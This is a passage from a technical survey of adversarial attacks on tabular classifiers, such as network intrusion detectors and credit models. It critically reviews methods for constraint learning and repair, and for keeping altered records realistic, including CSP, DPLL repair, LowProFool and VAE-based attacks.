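The learned rules don't ensure that an altered flow still works as an attack. Intrusion datasets don't always include the original packets needed to check this by replay, so Sheatsley and colleagues gave every class a range for each feature. For a categorical feature, the range is the set of values observed in that class, and for a continuous feature it runs from the smallest observed value to the largest. The attack has to stay within these ranges when it alters a record and when it repairs one that breaks the learned rules.

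The paper's example is the packet rate, scaled to between 0 and 1. The observed denial-of-service flows have rates from about 0.75 to 1.0, so an altered denial-of-service flow must stay within that range. Some benign flows also have rates in this range, where the attacker tries to get the altered flow classified as benign. Without the limit, an attack could lower the rate to 0.1 and fool the detector with a flow that no longer floods its target. Packet rate is only an illustration and is not one of the 11 features in the NSL-KDD experiment.

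This approach addresses the problem more directly than the 2020 experiment, which froze random features. The ranges limit every feature, and the limits differ for each kind of attack. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that a flow within these ranges keeps its underlying behaviour. They say they validated this by hand, but they don't describe how.

A minimum and a maximum don't show how the values between them are distributed. Suppose that 9,999 denial-of-service flows have rates above 0.9 and one mislabelled flow has a rate of 0.05. The range then runs from 0.05 to 1.0, so an adversarial attack can lower a flood's rate to 0.05 and stay within the range. Ignoring the most extreme 1% of values would prevent this, but it would also exclude some genuine denial-of-service flows.

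The ranges also treat each feature separately. Here are two invented floods and an altered flow that combines the lower value of each feature:

| Flow | Packet rate | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Observed: many small packets | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Observed: fewer, larger packets | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Altered | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The altered flow is within both ranges, although it has neither the packet rate of the first flood nor the volume of the second. The rules may not exclude it, because the algorithm learns them from all the classes together. If any benign flow in the data has that combination of packet rate and volume, the rules must allow it.

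Sometimes the ranges are too strict. A flood with a rate of 0.70 might still disable a small server, but the attack cannot use that rate if every recorded flood was faster. So if an attack fails under these ranges, a working one may still exist.

### What it costs to learn the rules

The 2021 experiments used two datasets, NSL-KDD and Phishing. Phishing contains 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones, with features such as the length of the web address.

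| | NSL-KDD | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Features before and after reduction | 41, 11 | 48, 10 |
| Candidate clauses at k = 1 | About 10,000 | About 8,400 |
| Clauses kept, learning from all the data | 5,330 | 1,995 |
| Clauses kept, learning from training data only | 5,874 | 2,143 |
| Unseen test records that break a clause | 401 (1.7%) | 14 (0.45%) |
| Time to check the clauses | 180 seconds | 7 seconds |
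| Total time, including clustering | Just over 3 days | About 1 day |

A new record can only delete clauses, so more data leaves fewer of them. The test records removed another 544 clauses on NSL-KDD and 148 on Phishing. Sheatsley and colleagues used the rules learned from all the data in their attack experiments, so every unaltered test record was guaranteed to satisfy them. A defender cannot learn from future traffic and would have the slightly stricter rules learned from the training data.

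The test records are real, so those that break a clause are false rejections. Sheatsley and colleagues take the low rates as evidence that the rules generalise to unseen data. They suggest that network operators could use violations to find flows that deserve attention or to detect changes in traffic patterns. At a rate of 1.7%, an operator would receive about 17,000 warnings per million ordinary flows. The low rates don't measure soundness, however, since an empty set of rules would reject no test records.

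The time to check the clauses grows in proportion to

$$|E| \times \prod_i |X_i|$$

where $|E|$ is the number of records and $|X_i|$ is the number of values or bins for feature $i$. Twice as many records take twice as long, but each extra feature at least doubles the work. On CICDDoS2019, a dataset with 2.5 million records, the check took 76 minutes after the researchers had reduced the number of features. Clustering took far longer than checking on the two main datasets, because OPTICS compares values in pairs. It could be made much cheaper: on a random 1% of the NSL-KDD training data, OPTICS consistently found 16 of the 18 clusters.

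Raising $k$ can greatly increase the computation. A feature with 20 values has 20 sets of size one but 184,756 sets of size ten, and the algorithm multiplies these numbers across all the features. Ben-Tov and colleagues consider every setting except $k=1$ intractable in practice. By this count, the largest $k$ has no more candidates than $k=1$, but it only memorises the data. The settings in between might offer a better balance, but they take more computation.

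Using all 41 NSL-KDD features would have been infeasible even at $k=1$. With just two values each, they would produce about 2.2 trillion candidate clauses, which would take more than 1,000 years to check at the measured speed. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore kept 11 features, following an earlier study that had found many of the others redundant. The detector's accuracy fell from 77% to 70%, which they call a minor effect, although it means about 30% more errors. The reduction had little effect on accuracy for Phishing, where ten features were enough to exceed 94%.

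The 11 NSL-KDD features kept in the 2021 study include neither the protocol nor the service. The algorithm therefore could not learn that SSH requires TCP or that UDP flows have no TCP flags, although the paper uses rules like these to explain domain constraints. The 2020 rules were all restrictions tied to the protocol. Both studies used NSL-KDD, but they tested different constraints on different detectors, so the 2021 results cannot refute the 2020 conclusion about protocol rules.

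## 2021: Constrained Saliency Projection and what projection undoes

AJSMA, the 2020 attack, adjusts a flow after every change so that it obeys the protocol rules. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues instead let the attack finish without regard to the learned rules, then used a logic solver to look for a valid record close to the result. They began with PGD, but the solver often failed on its output. They suspected that PGD changes too many features at once, so they designed the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), which changes one feature per round. They concluded from their tests that domain constraints make a model more robust.

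### One feature, one small step

In each round $r$, CSP computes the Jacobian at the current record $x^r$ and builds a saliency map $S$ for the target class $t$:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{sgn}\, \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = \mathrm{sgn} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \\ \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

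It then moves the feature with the largest score, ignoring the sign, by a step $\alpha$:

$$i = \arg\max_j |S_j|, \qquad x_i^{r+1} = x_i^r + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(S_i)$$

The sign of the score gives the direction of the change. In the four-feature example, the scores are 0.06, -0.20, 0 and 0.03, so CSP lowers feature 2. AJSMA makes the same choice, because the two attacks give every feature a score of the same size. They differ in what they do with it:

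| | AJSMA (2020) | CSP (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a numerical feature | One step of unreported size | 0.01 per round |
| Can it select a feature again? | No | Yes |
| Rules | Protocol rules, after every change | Learned rules, after the last change |
| Goal in the tests | Malicious flows classified as benign | Any wrong class |

Small steps let CSP follow the derivatives as they change and reverse a move that stops helping. However, its published formulas include no search domain. An attacker would have to set the scores of immutable features to zero, and the program must also skip any feature that has reached the end of its range.

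CSP also has an untargeted version, which puts the true class in place of the target and reverses the signs of the Jacobian.

The change of goal makes the results hard to compare with those of 2020. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues counted a success when a malicious flow passed as benign. In 2021 they measured the model's accuracy on the whole test set, so the attack also counts as more effective when the model mistakes a probe for a denial-of-service attack or flags harmless traffic as malicious. Such errors may waste the defender's time, but they don't help an intruder get past the detector.

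### How the repair works

The repair uses the Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland algorithm (DPLL), a standard method for deciding whether a set of logical clauses can all be true together. For each altered record, the program works as follows:

1. It checks the record against every learned clause. If the record satisfies them all, the program leaves it alone.
2. Otherwise, it counts how many clauses each feature's current value satisfies.
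3. It frees the features with the lowest counts, up to 20% of the total, and keeps the others at their altered values. With 10 or 11 features, this frees at most two.
4. DPLL searches for values of the freed features that satisfy every clause. It makes any choice that the clauses force, then guesses a value and goes back to try another if the guess leads to a contradiction.
5. If DPLL moves a numerical feature to a different bin, the program sets it to the edge of that bin nearest the altered value.

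In the earlier example with two protocols and three services, suppose an attack switches an SSH flow from TCP to UDP, which the rules forbid. If the program frees the service, DPLL can assign DNS or NTP, both of which can run over UDP. If it frees the protocol, the only valid value is TCP, which restores the original flow. Both repairs satisfy the rules, but an intruder who needs a remote login can't use DNS or NTP instead.

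Changing a feature can break only clauses that its old value satisfied, so it makes sense to free the features with the lowest counts. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same selection in 2025, but they describe it as a way to avoid freeing the most constrained features, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues describe the features with low counts as the most constrained. The 2025 method also searches for the smallest number of features that allows a repair, instead of fixing the limit at 20%.

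The counts partly reflect how many values a feature has. At $k=1$, every clause names exactly one value of each feature, so the clauses are split among that feature's values. Each bin of a two-bin numerical feature satisfies half the clauses on average. The connection flag in NSL-KDD has 11 values, each of which can satisfy at most about 1,000 of the 5,330 clauses. The program therefore probably freed the flag often, even though the flag records how a connection ended, which depends partly on the target machine.

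A repair is less likely to exist when the attack has moved more features into unusual bins. The NSL-KDD rules were close to a list of the bin combinations in the data, so, roughly speaking, DPLL could succeed only if some recorded flow had the same bins in the nine features that the program kept. Such a flow is likely to exist when the attack has changed one or two features and much less likely when it has changed all 11.

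### What happened to the altered records

The NSL-KDD network had two hidden layers, with 60 and 32 neurons, and the Phishing network had one layer of 20. Sheatsley and colleagues ran both attacks for up to 35 rounds on the test records. In each round, an attack could move a numerical feature by 0.01 and a yes-or-no or categorical one by a full 1. These are the results that they state in numbers:

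| | PGD | CSP |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid rate after 10 rounds | Nearly 60% | 10% in the worst case |
| Highest invalid rate | 82% | No figure quoted |
| Phishing records that DPLL could not repair | About 40% | Almost none |
| Model accuracy regained through repair | Up to 34% | No figure quoted |

On both datasets, at least 60% of the records PGD altered broke a rule after more than 10 rounds. Every unaltered test record satisfied the rules, so the attack caused all of these violations. Because the rates include altered records that the model still classified correctly, they don't show what share of PGD's successes were invalid.

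Ten rounds of PGD change a record much more than ten rounds of CSP. PGD can move each of the nine numerical NSL-KDD features by 0.10, for a total of 0.90. CSP moves one feature per round, so its numerical changes add up to at most 0.10. A numerical feature can break a rule only by entering a different bin, so CSP's smaller changes give it fewer chances to break one. PGD can also switch the connection flag in its first round, before the numerical features have changed enough to match it.

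CSP's invalid rate may be lower partly because CSP did less damage to the model's accuracy. A comparison at equal strength would run the attacks until they all fooled the model equally often, then count the invalid records.

The repair test also favours CSP because the solver can free only a limited number of features. With a limit of two, it may be able to fix any problem in a record where CSP changed only two features, but it must leave at least eight altered values in place where PGD changed ten. Sheatsley and colleagues make a similar point and conclude that saliency attacks, and l0 attacks in general, may suit constrained data better. That is plausible, but a high repair rate doesn't mean that the repaired records still fool the model. The solver may free the feature that CSP pushed into an unusual bin and undo the change.

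### Failed repairs count as correct classifications

Sheatsley and colleagues measured accuracy after repair with a rule that has a large effect on the results. If a record still broke a constraint after repair, they counted it as correctly classified, whatever the model predicted. The reported accuracy is therefore

$$A = u + (1-u)c$$

where $u$ is the share of records that remain invalid and $c$ is the model's accuracy on the rest. Here are two invented cases, each with 100 altered records that the model misclassified before repair:

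| Outcome | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Still invalid after repair | 40 | 0 |
| Valid, and the model is correct | 0 | 40 |
| Valid, and the model is wrong | 60 | 60 |
| Reported accuracy | 40% | 40% |

In case 1, the model misclassifies every altered record. Its reported accuracy comes entirely from the solver's failures, and a solver that could free a third feature might lower that accuracy. In case 2, the reported accuracy is the same, but the model recovers because the repair undid the attack.

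Case 1 could account for much of the Phishing result. DPLL failed to repair about 40% of PGD's records, and the model's accuracy recovered by 34%, which presumably means percentage points. If both figures come from a similar number of rounds, failed repairs alone could explain the whole gain. They probably don't, because Sheatsley and colleagues also report that when PGD ran for few rounds, DPLL repaired most of its records and the model then classified many of them correctly. The paper doesn't report how much of the gain came from failed repairs and how much from successful ones. On NSL-KDD, Sheatsley and colleagues state directly that longer PGD runs produced more records that DPLL could not repair, and that this increased the model's accuracy.

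The rule can make reported accuracy higher under attack than without one. The NSL-KDD model classified only 70% of unaltered flows correctly. If the solver failed on every altered flow, the reported accuracy under attack would be 100%, because even flows that the model had misclassified before they were altered would count as correct.

There is a reasonable case for scoring attacks by this rule, since a record that cannot occur is no threat. The feasible success rate treats such records the same way. But an attack's failure under this rule is not evidence that the model is strong. The original record was always valid in these tests, so a solver free to change every feature could always find a valid record, if only by restoring the original. A failed repair therefore shows only that two features weren't enough, and some other valid record might still fool the model.

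CSP offers a cleaner test because DPLL repaired nearly all of its records, so the counting rule could distort the result only slightly. Sheatsley and colleagues plot the model's accuracy under CSP before and after repair but don't give the values. But after 10 rounds, at least 90% of CSP's records already satisfied the rules, and repair leaves such records unchanged. Enforcing the rules could therefore raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points at that stage. The corresponding limit for PGD was nearly 60 points.

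So the only figure they quote for added robustness comes from PGD, the attack they found poorly suited to constrained data. They also call the gain notable because they had done nothing to secure the models, and suggest that combining constraints with a hardened model could make attacks very difficult. But the repair doesn't change the classifier, which would still misclassify the invalid records. A defender benefits from the rules only if such records can't occur or the system checks for them.

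### What a repair can undo

In the 4-by-4 domain from the previous experiments, the data contain (A,4), (B,4), (C,4) and (D,1), and the rule learned at $k=1$ is "first is D or second is 4". Suppose a classifier labels a record malicious if the second feature is 4 and benign otherwise. An attacker starts from (A,4) and changes the 4 to a 1. The classifier labels (A,1) benign, but this record violates the rule.

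| Features free to change | Valid records available | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Second only | (A,4) | Malicious |
| First only | (D,1) | Benign |
| Both | (A,4), (B,4), (C,4), (D,4) | Malicious |
| Both | (D,1), (D,2), (D,3) | Benign |

If the first feature is immutable, the original record, (A,4), is the only one in the feasible set. Repair can only return that record, so the attack fails. Any other method would fail too, so in this case the constraint does protect the model.

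Now suppose that the first feature can change, but the program allows only the second to change. The repair again returns (A,4) and the attack fails, but (D,1) is now valid and fools the classifier. An experiment that reports only accuracy after repair would give the same result in both cases, although the model is safe in the first and vulnerable in the second.

When both features are free, the outcome depends on which valid record the solver returns. DPLL stops at the first solution it finds without checking the classifier's output, so it may move the record back across the class boundary. With so few freed features, avoiding this takes little compute. Two features with two bins each have four combinations, and the connection flag with a two-bin feature has 22. A program could list the valid combinations, run the classifier on each and keep any that it still misclassifies. Numerical values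 within a bin would add more possibilities, but even the short list would be a stronger test. Sheatsley and colleagues don't report trying this.

The repair can also change more than the attack was allowed to. In the table, the attacker changed one feature, but the successful repair (D,1) differs from the original in both. Ten rounds of PGD move a numerical feature by at most 0.10, but the solver may then move it to a bin much further away. Sheatsley and colleagues describe the 20% as an additional budget, so the number of rounds understates how far some repaired records lie from the originals. This error favours the attacker and the counting rule favours the defender, but the published results don't show which effect is larger.

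Finally, the solver can only enforce the rules it has. An attack that moved (A,4) to (A,2) could end up at (D,2) after repair and count as a success, even if D requires a 1. If (A,1) is legal but missing from the data, the repair may turn an attacker's working (A,1) record back into (A,4).

Dyrmishi and colleagues warn in their review of attacks on tabular data that incomplete or badly specified constraints can let invalid records through or restrict the attack too much. This matters beyond the 2021 tests because 14 of the 53 studies they examined used projection.

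### Islands of valid records

Sheatsley and colleagues first tried to keep every intermediate record valid, then settled on repairing the record at the end. They found that the rules sometimes created "archipelagos", in which an attack could move only within a small region around the original record. They compare the inputs of an unconstrained domain to a supercontinent. They infer that ordinary attacks exaggerate the danger to models in constrained domains, sometimes by a large margin. They give no figures for how often attacks were confined in this way or how large the regions were.

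The strictest rules for the 4-by-4 domain, learned at $k=3$, produce such an island because they accept only the four observed records. An attack that changes one feature at a time can move between (A,4), (B,4) and (C,4), but it can't reach (D,1) without passing through an invalid record such as (A,1) or (D,4). The $k=1$ rule accepts (D,4), which connects (D,1) to the other three records. If D really requires a 1, that connection exists only because the learned rule is too loose.

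The islands explain why an attack algorithm might get stuck, but they don't show that the detector is safe. An intruder sends only the final traffic, not the versions the program considered on the way. If (D,1) is valid and fools the detector, it is dangerous even if no series of small valid steps leads to it. The distance between islands would matter if the attacker had a strict limit on the size of the change.

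Repairing the record at the end can get an attack across these gaps. Starting from (A,4), the attack passes through the invalid record (A,1), and the solver can then move it to (D,1). However, the solver makes this last change without using the classifier. An attack that enforces the rules at every step computes its next derivatives at a valid record, so it can account for any changes the rules forced, and it can stop as soon as the model misclassifies a valid record. But if it may change only one feature at a time, it can get stuck on one side of a gap.

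Coordinated changes, such as AJSMA's protocol switches and FENCE's updates to families of related features, remove much of this difficulty. The 2019 comparison on malicious web domains also suggests that it matters when the constraints are enforced, since FENCE nearly always succeeded while a standard attack followed by repair almost never did. That repair was simpler than DPLL, so the gap doesn't apply directly to the 2021 experiments.

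An attack can also repair a record, check whether it still fools the classifier, and continue from the repaired version if it doesn't. The constrained version of PGD in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) applies a repair in every round:

$$x^{(k+1)} = R_\Omega\big(P_S(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} \nabla \mathcal{L})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = l(h(x), y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x, \omega)$$

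Here $k$ is the round, $\eta^{(k)}$ is the step size, $P_S$ pulls the record back within the size limit and $R_\Omega$ repairs it. The term $l(h(x), y)$ is the model's error on the correct class. Each penalty measures how far the record is from satisfying a constraint, and is zero if the constraint is satisfied. The attack can pass through invalid records, but the penalties steer it back towards valid ones during the search for a record that fools the model.

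The repair in an earlier version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), is deliberately limited. It rounds whole-number features towards their original values, which keeps them within their bounds, and recalculates any feature that must equal a formula. It leaves other relations to the penalties, because repairing one could break another and leave the program cycling between repairs. In the paper's formula for the attack, the repair comes after the size limit, so recalculating a feature could push the record back outside that limit.

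With simpler rules, a program can guarantee a repair. *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (2024) uses only linear inequalities as constraints, such as a minimum that must not exceed a maximum. A repair layer goes through the features in a set order and changes an invalid record as little as possible until it satisfies every inequality. This removes the solver failures that complicate the 2021 results, but the smallest repair may still return the record to its original class. Solver-based repair has also remained in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tests its models with the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, which first perturbs a record and then lets a solver change some of its features.

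## 2019 to 2026: from allowed ranges to closeness to the data distribution

The class-specific ranges of 2021 limit each feature separately. Other researchers have set a stricter standard, that the whole record should look typical of the data.

Suppose the flows in a dataset average 50 packets and 40 kilobytes, with standard deviations of 20 packets and 16 kilobytes. The two features have a correlation of 0.9, because flows with more packets usually carry more bytes. The recorded ranges are 10 to 100 packets and 5 to 80 kilobytes. Two flows of 80 packets, one with 64 kilobytes and the other with 16 kilobytes, are both within these ranges. The second flow breaks no protocol rule, but its packets average 200 bytes instead of the usual 800.

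The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual such a combination is. For a record $x$, with the data's mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

With two features, this simplifies to

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the distances from the mean in standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation. The last column below assumes that the data follow a normal distribution, which real traffic rarely does.

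| Flow | $z_1$, $z_2$ | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Flows at least this unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 packets, 64 kilobytes | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.12 | 1.54 | 31% |
| 80 packets, 16 kilobytes | 1.5, -1.5 | 2.12 | 6.71 | About 1 in 6 billion |

This standard can conflict with a low l0 distance. If an attack starts from an average flow and raises only the packet count to 80, the result has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.44. If it also raises the bytes to 64 kilobytes, the distance is 1.54. An attack like JSMA, which changes few features, may therefore produce a less typical record than one that changes more.

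### LowProFool: avoiding the features an expert checks

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, considered a loan applicant who gives false information. They assumed that a bank's expert would check important features such as income and pay little attention to others, such as the number of pets. Their attack, LowProFool, looks for a change $r$ that minimises

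$$g(r) = \mathcal{L}(x+r, t) + \lambda \lVert v \odot r \rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on the target class $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature's change is multiplied by its weight in $v$. The weight is the size of the feature's correlation with the label, which stands in for the expert's judgement. If income has a weight of 0.9 and pets a weight of 0.1, changing income by 0.1 adds more to the penalty (0.09) than changing pets by 0.5 (0.05). LowProFool follows the gradient of $g$, clips each feature to its observed range, and returns the version with the smallest weighted change that fools the model.

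The attack therefore depends on a mismatch between the model and the expert. JSMA doesn't consider whether anyone would check the features it changes.

Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on neural networks trained on four credit datasets. They compared it with DeepFool, an image attack that treats the model as roughly linear and takes the shortest l2 step across the class boundary. Each cell gives LowProFool's result first:

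| Dataset | Success | Mean l2 change | Mean weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% / 99.6% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% / 99.6% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

LowProFool made larger changes than DeepFool but put them in features with less weight. It was likely to do better on the weighted measure because it minimises that measure and DeepFool doesn't. Comparing the changes with the distances between real applicants is more informative. On Default Credit Card, the average weighted change was 5.9% of the distance from an applicant to the nearest other applicant, but on Australian Credit it was about four times that distance.

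The researchers dropped unordered categorical columns and treated whole numbers as continuous, which avoided the problem of one-hot encoding. They also weighted each feature separately. If the number of bytes in a flow correlates weakly with the label, LowProFool can cut it from 64 kilobytes to 16 with little penalty and produce the unusual flow in the first table.

### Letting the covariance shape the change

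A limit on the size of a change can take correlations into account. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-Uniform Perturbations*, replaced the usual limit $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon$ with

$$\lVert \Omega\delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

where the matrix $\Omega$ comes from the data. If it contains only a weight for each feature, the limit resembles LowProFool's penalty. If $p=2$ and $\Omega^\top\Omega = \Sigma^{-1}$, the limit becomes $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta \le \epsilon^2$, which allows larger changes in directions where the data vary more. In the flow example, the attack can move about 4.4 times as far by raising packets and bytes together as by raising one and lowering the other, measured in standard deviations.

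Erdemir and colleagues used these limits mainly for defence. They trained classifiers for malware, credit risk and spam on examples generated within the limits, and reported that this protected the models better against realistic attacks than training with uniform limits. Such training concentrates on changes that resemble real variation in the data instead of protecting equally in every direction.

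The limit applies to the change, so it doesn't guarantee that the final record is typical. An attack that makes a small change to an unusual flow will end with another unusual flow.

### Measuring how noticeable an attack is

By 2024, researchers were using several different measures of whether an attack on tabular data would be noticed. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, organised them into seven properties:

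| Property | How they assessed it |
|---|---|
| Proximity | l2 or l-infinity distance from the original |
| Sparsity | l0 distance |
| Deviation | Mahalanobis length of the change, $\sqrt{\delta V^{-1}\delta^\top}$, with $V$ the covariance matrix |
| Sensitivity | Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's standard deviation |
| Immutability | Whether fixed features such as race changed |
| Feasibility | Whether values stayed realistic, using medical reference ranges |
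| Feature interdependency | Whether related features still agreed, judged from examples |

Like the 2021 limit, their deviation measures the change, not the final record. Cutting the 64-kilobyte flow to 16 kilobytes has a deviation of 6.88. Raising the 16-kilobyte flow to 64 kilobytes has the same deviation, even though it turns a very unusual flow into an ordinary one.

The same problem affects proximity, sparsity and sensitivity. He and colleagues illustrate perceptibility by placing an original medical record beside its altered version, where the differences are obvious. But a bank or an intrusion detector normally receives only the altered record, so it can check whether that record is typical but can't measure its distance from the original. These distances matter more to the attacker, who may have to pay for each change.

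He and colleagues ran five attacks: PGD, its single-step version, DeepFool, LowProFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack with an l2 distance. They used five datasets and three kinds of model: logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a neural network. Here are two of the attacks on the neural network:

| Dataset | Model accuracy | PGD success | PGD deviation | Carlini and Wagner success | Carlini and Wagner deviation |
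|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 85.2% | 85.2% | 0.079 | 45.2% | 0.028 |
| German Credit | 79.0% | 78.7% | 0.160 | 62.0% | 0.100 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 81.1% | 80.9% | 0.056 | 72.1% | 0.028 |
| Diabetes | 75.3% | 72.7% | 0.149 | 71.9% | 0.034 |
| Breast Cancer | 97.4% | 96.9% | 0.355 | 82.8% | 0.062 |

PGD's success rates are almost the same as the model's accuracy, probably because of how the researchers calculated them. They defined the success rate as the share of altered records that the model misclassified. With two classes, an attack that reverses every prediction also corrects the model's original mistakes, so its success rate equals the model's original accuracy. PGD therefore probably reversed nearly every prediction on all five datasets. Its higher rate on Breast Cancer than on Diabetes doesn't mean that the Breast Cancer model was easier to fool.

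The researchers concluded that success trades off against imperceptibility, partly because successful examples from DeepFool, LowProFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack had larger changes than unsuccessful ones. However, the unsuccessful group may contain many records that the model misclassified before the attack and classified correctly after it. Such records often lie near the class boundary, so small changes can move them across it.

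The comparison between attacks is better evidence, but the trade-off it shows varies widely between datasets. The Carlini and Wagner attack had a lower deviation than PGD on every dataset in the table, but its success rate was 40 points lower on Adult and less than one point lower on Diabetes. It ran for at most ten iterations, so some of its failures may be due to that limit rather than a need for larger changes.

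DeepFool changed one COMPAS defendant's age from 80 to 18 but left the age category at "greater than 45". Against the neural network trained on the Adult dataset, it changed race in about 10% of records. PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack never changed race, which He and colleagues attribute to the one-hot encoding rather than to any rule in the attacks.

LowProFool raised one patient's body mass index from 29.7 to 67.1 and glucose from 74 to 199. It gave another patient the same two values, presumably because the attack clipped both features at their maximums in the data. Body mass index and glucose also had the most weight in the logistic regression model. Penalizing changes to important features and limiting values to the observed range were therefore not enough to keep the result realistic.

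He and colleagues describe JSMA but did not test it. This leaves a gap in their sparsity results, because the attacks they did test changed almost every numerical feature, on average at least 7.4 of 8 on Diabetes and 29.8 of 30 on Breast Cancer. These figures exclude the Carlini and Wagner attack on the linear support vector classifier, which rarely succeeded. JSMA would probably have changed far fewer features, but the flow example suggests that its deviation might not have been lower.

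*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that evaluated five attacks on four models and eleven datasets. It measured success, proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity. The last four need no expert judgement, so they are practical to measure across many datasets, but an attack can score well on all four while changing an immutable feature. The benchmark's overview of common white-box attacks doesn't include JSMA.

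### Searching inside a generative model

An attack can also restrict its search to records that are plausible under a model of the data. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the record from the code. Training penalises rebuilding errors and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that nearby codes produce similar records. He, Stevens and colleagues also trained a classifier on the codes to help separate the classes.

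The attack encodes a record as $z$, adds a small change $\delta$ to the code, and decodes the result as $\tilde{x}$. It looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda \max\Big(f(\tilde{x})_y - \max_{i \neq y} f(\tilde{x})_i + \kappa,\; 0\Big) + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

where $f$ gives the target classifier's logits, $y$ is the true class and $\kappa$ is the required margin of misclassification. The search continues for up to 300 rounds. Because the decoder chooses one category for each categorical feature, it cannot produce a protocol that is nine-tenths TCP. It can also change correlated features together, since a single number in the code may affect several of them.

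The researchers tested this on six datasets and three kinds of model. They measured the outlier rate, the share of altered records whose latent codes lay too far from those of the training data by Mahalanobis distance. Their "in-distribution success rate" multiplies the success rate by the share of records that are not outliers. These are the results on a standard neural network:

| Dataset | PGD success | PGD outliers | PGD in-distribution success | VAE attack success | VAE attack outliers | VAE attack in-distribution success |
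|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German Credit | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity | 62.6% | 0% | 62.6% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| PenDigits | 85.4% | 0.5% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| Covertype | 95.0% | 100% | 0% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 56.7% |

He and colleagues say that attacks using a VAE had lower outlier rates on all the datasets, but PGD had fewer outliers on Electricity and PenDigits. The VAE attack had its largest advantages on Phishing and Covertype, where every PGD record was an outlier. PGD used the same size limit throughout, and a smaller one might have produced fewer outliers.

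The outlier test is also flawed as printed, because it compares the Mahalanobis distance with a chi-square cut-off meant for the squared distance. For a code of 16 numbers, the cut-off is 26.3, so the test should flag distances above about 5.1, but the printed formula flags only those above 26.3. If the program used that formula, many records that passed may still have been unusual. The test also measures distance in the latent space of the same VAE that generated the attack's records, which may favour this attack over PGD. A separately trained detector would give a fairer comparison.

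Multiplying the two rates can also misstate how many records were both successful and typical. Suppose half of an attack's records succeed and half are outliers. The formula gives 25%, but the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how many of the successes are outliers. Counting the records that meet both conditions would avoid this error.

The attack depends on how accurately the VAE rebuilds records. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, the VAE rebuilt 74% of categorical values correctly. Each record has 11 categorical features, so encoding and decoding it would change about three of them even with $\delta = 0$. Some of these could be immutable, and the published algorithm has no step that keeps immutable features fixed.

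He et al. didn't compare the attack with JSMA, but they tried to make it change fewer features. On Adult, it changed an average of 4.66 of the 12 features. A penalty that approximated the l0 distance left the average between 4.65 and 4.88. A penalty on the total size of the changes cut the success rate from 51% to 29%, yet the attack still changed 4.55 features on average. Undoing changes one at a time reduced the number of changed features for only one combination of dataset and model. The researchers infer that most of the changes were necessary for the attack. A decoder that has learned to keep correlated features consistent also can't easily change one without changing the others.

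### Typical of which class?

The VAE study compared altered records with the training data as a whole. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) instead trained a separate anomaly detector for each class and checked each altered record with the detector for the class the model predicted. A flow that the model labels benign, for example, should look like other benign flows.

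The class-specific ranges of 2021 instead keep an altered flow similar to its original class. An intruder may need a flow that still floods its target but also looks like typical benign traffic. Few such flows may exist if the two classes overlap little.

Itzhakev and colleagues tested seven black-box attacks on four tree-based models, using datasets on hateful Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video transmissions. Two attacks queried the model repeatedly, and the other five used a neural network as a substitute for it. Like JSMA, four of the substitute attacks changed a few important features at a time, though none of the seven was a version of JSMA. These four attacks ranked the features using a separate tree model, and each round added the next two features and one feature correlated with each.

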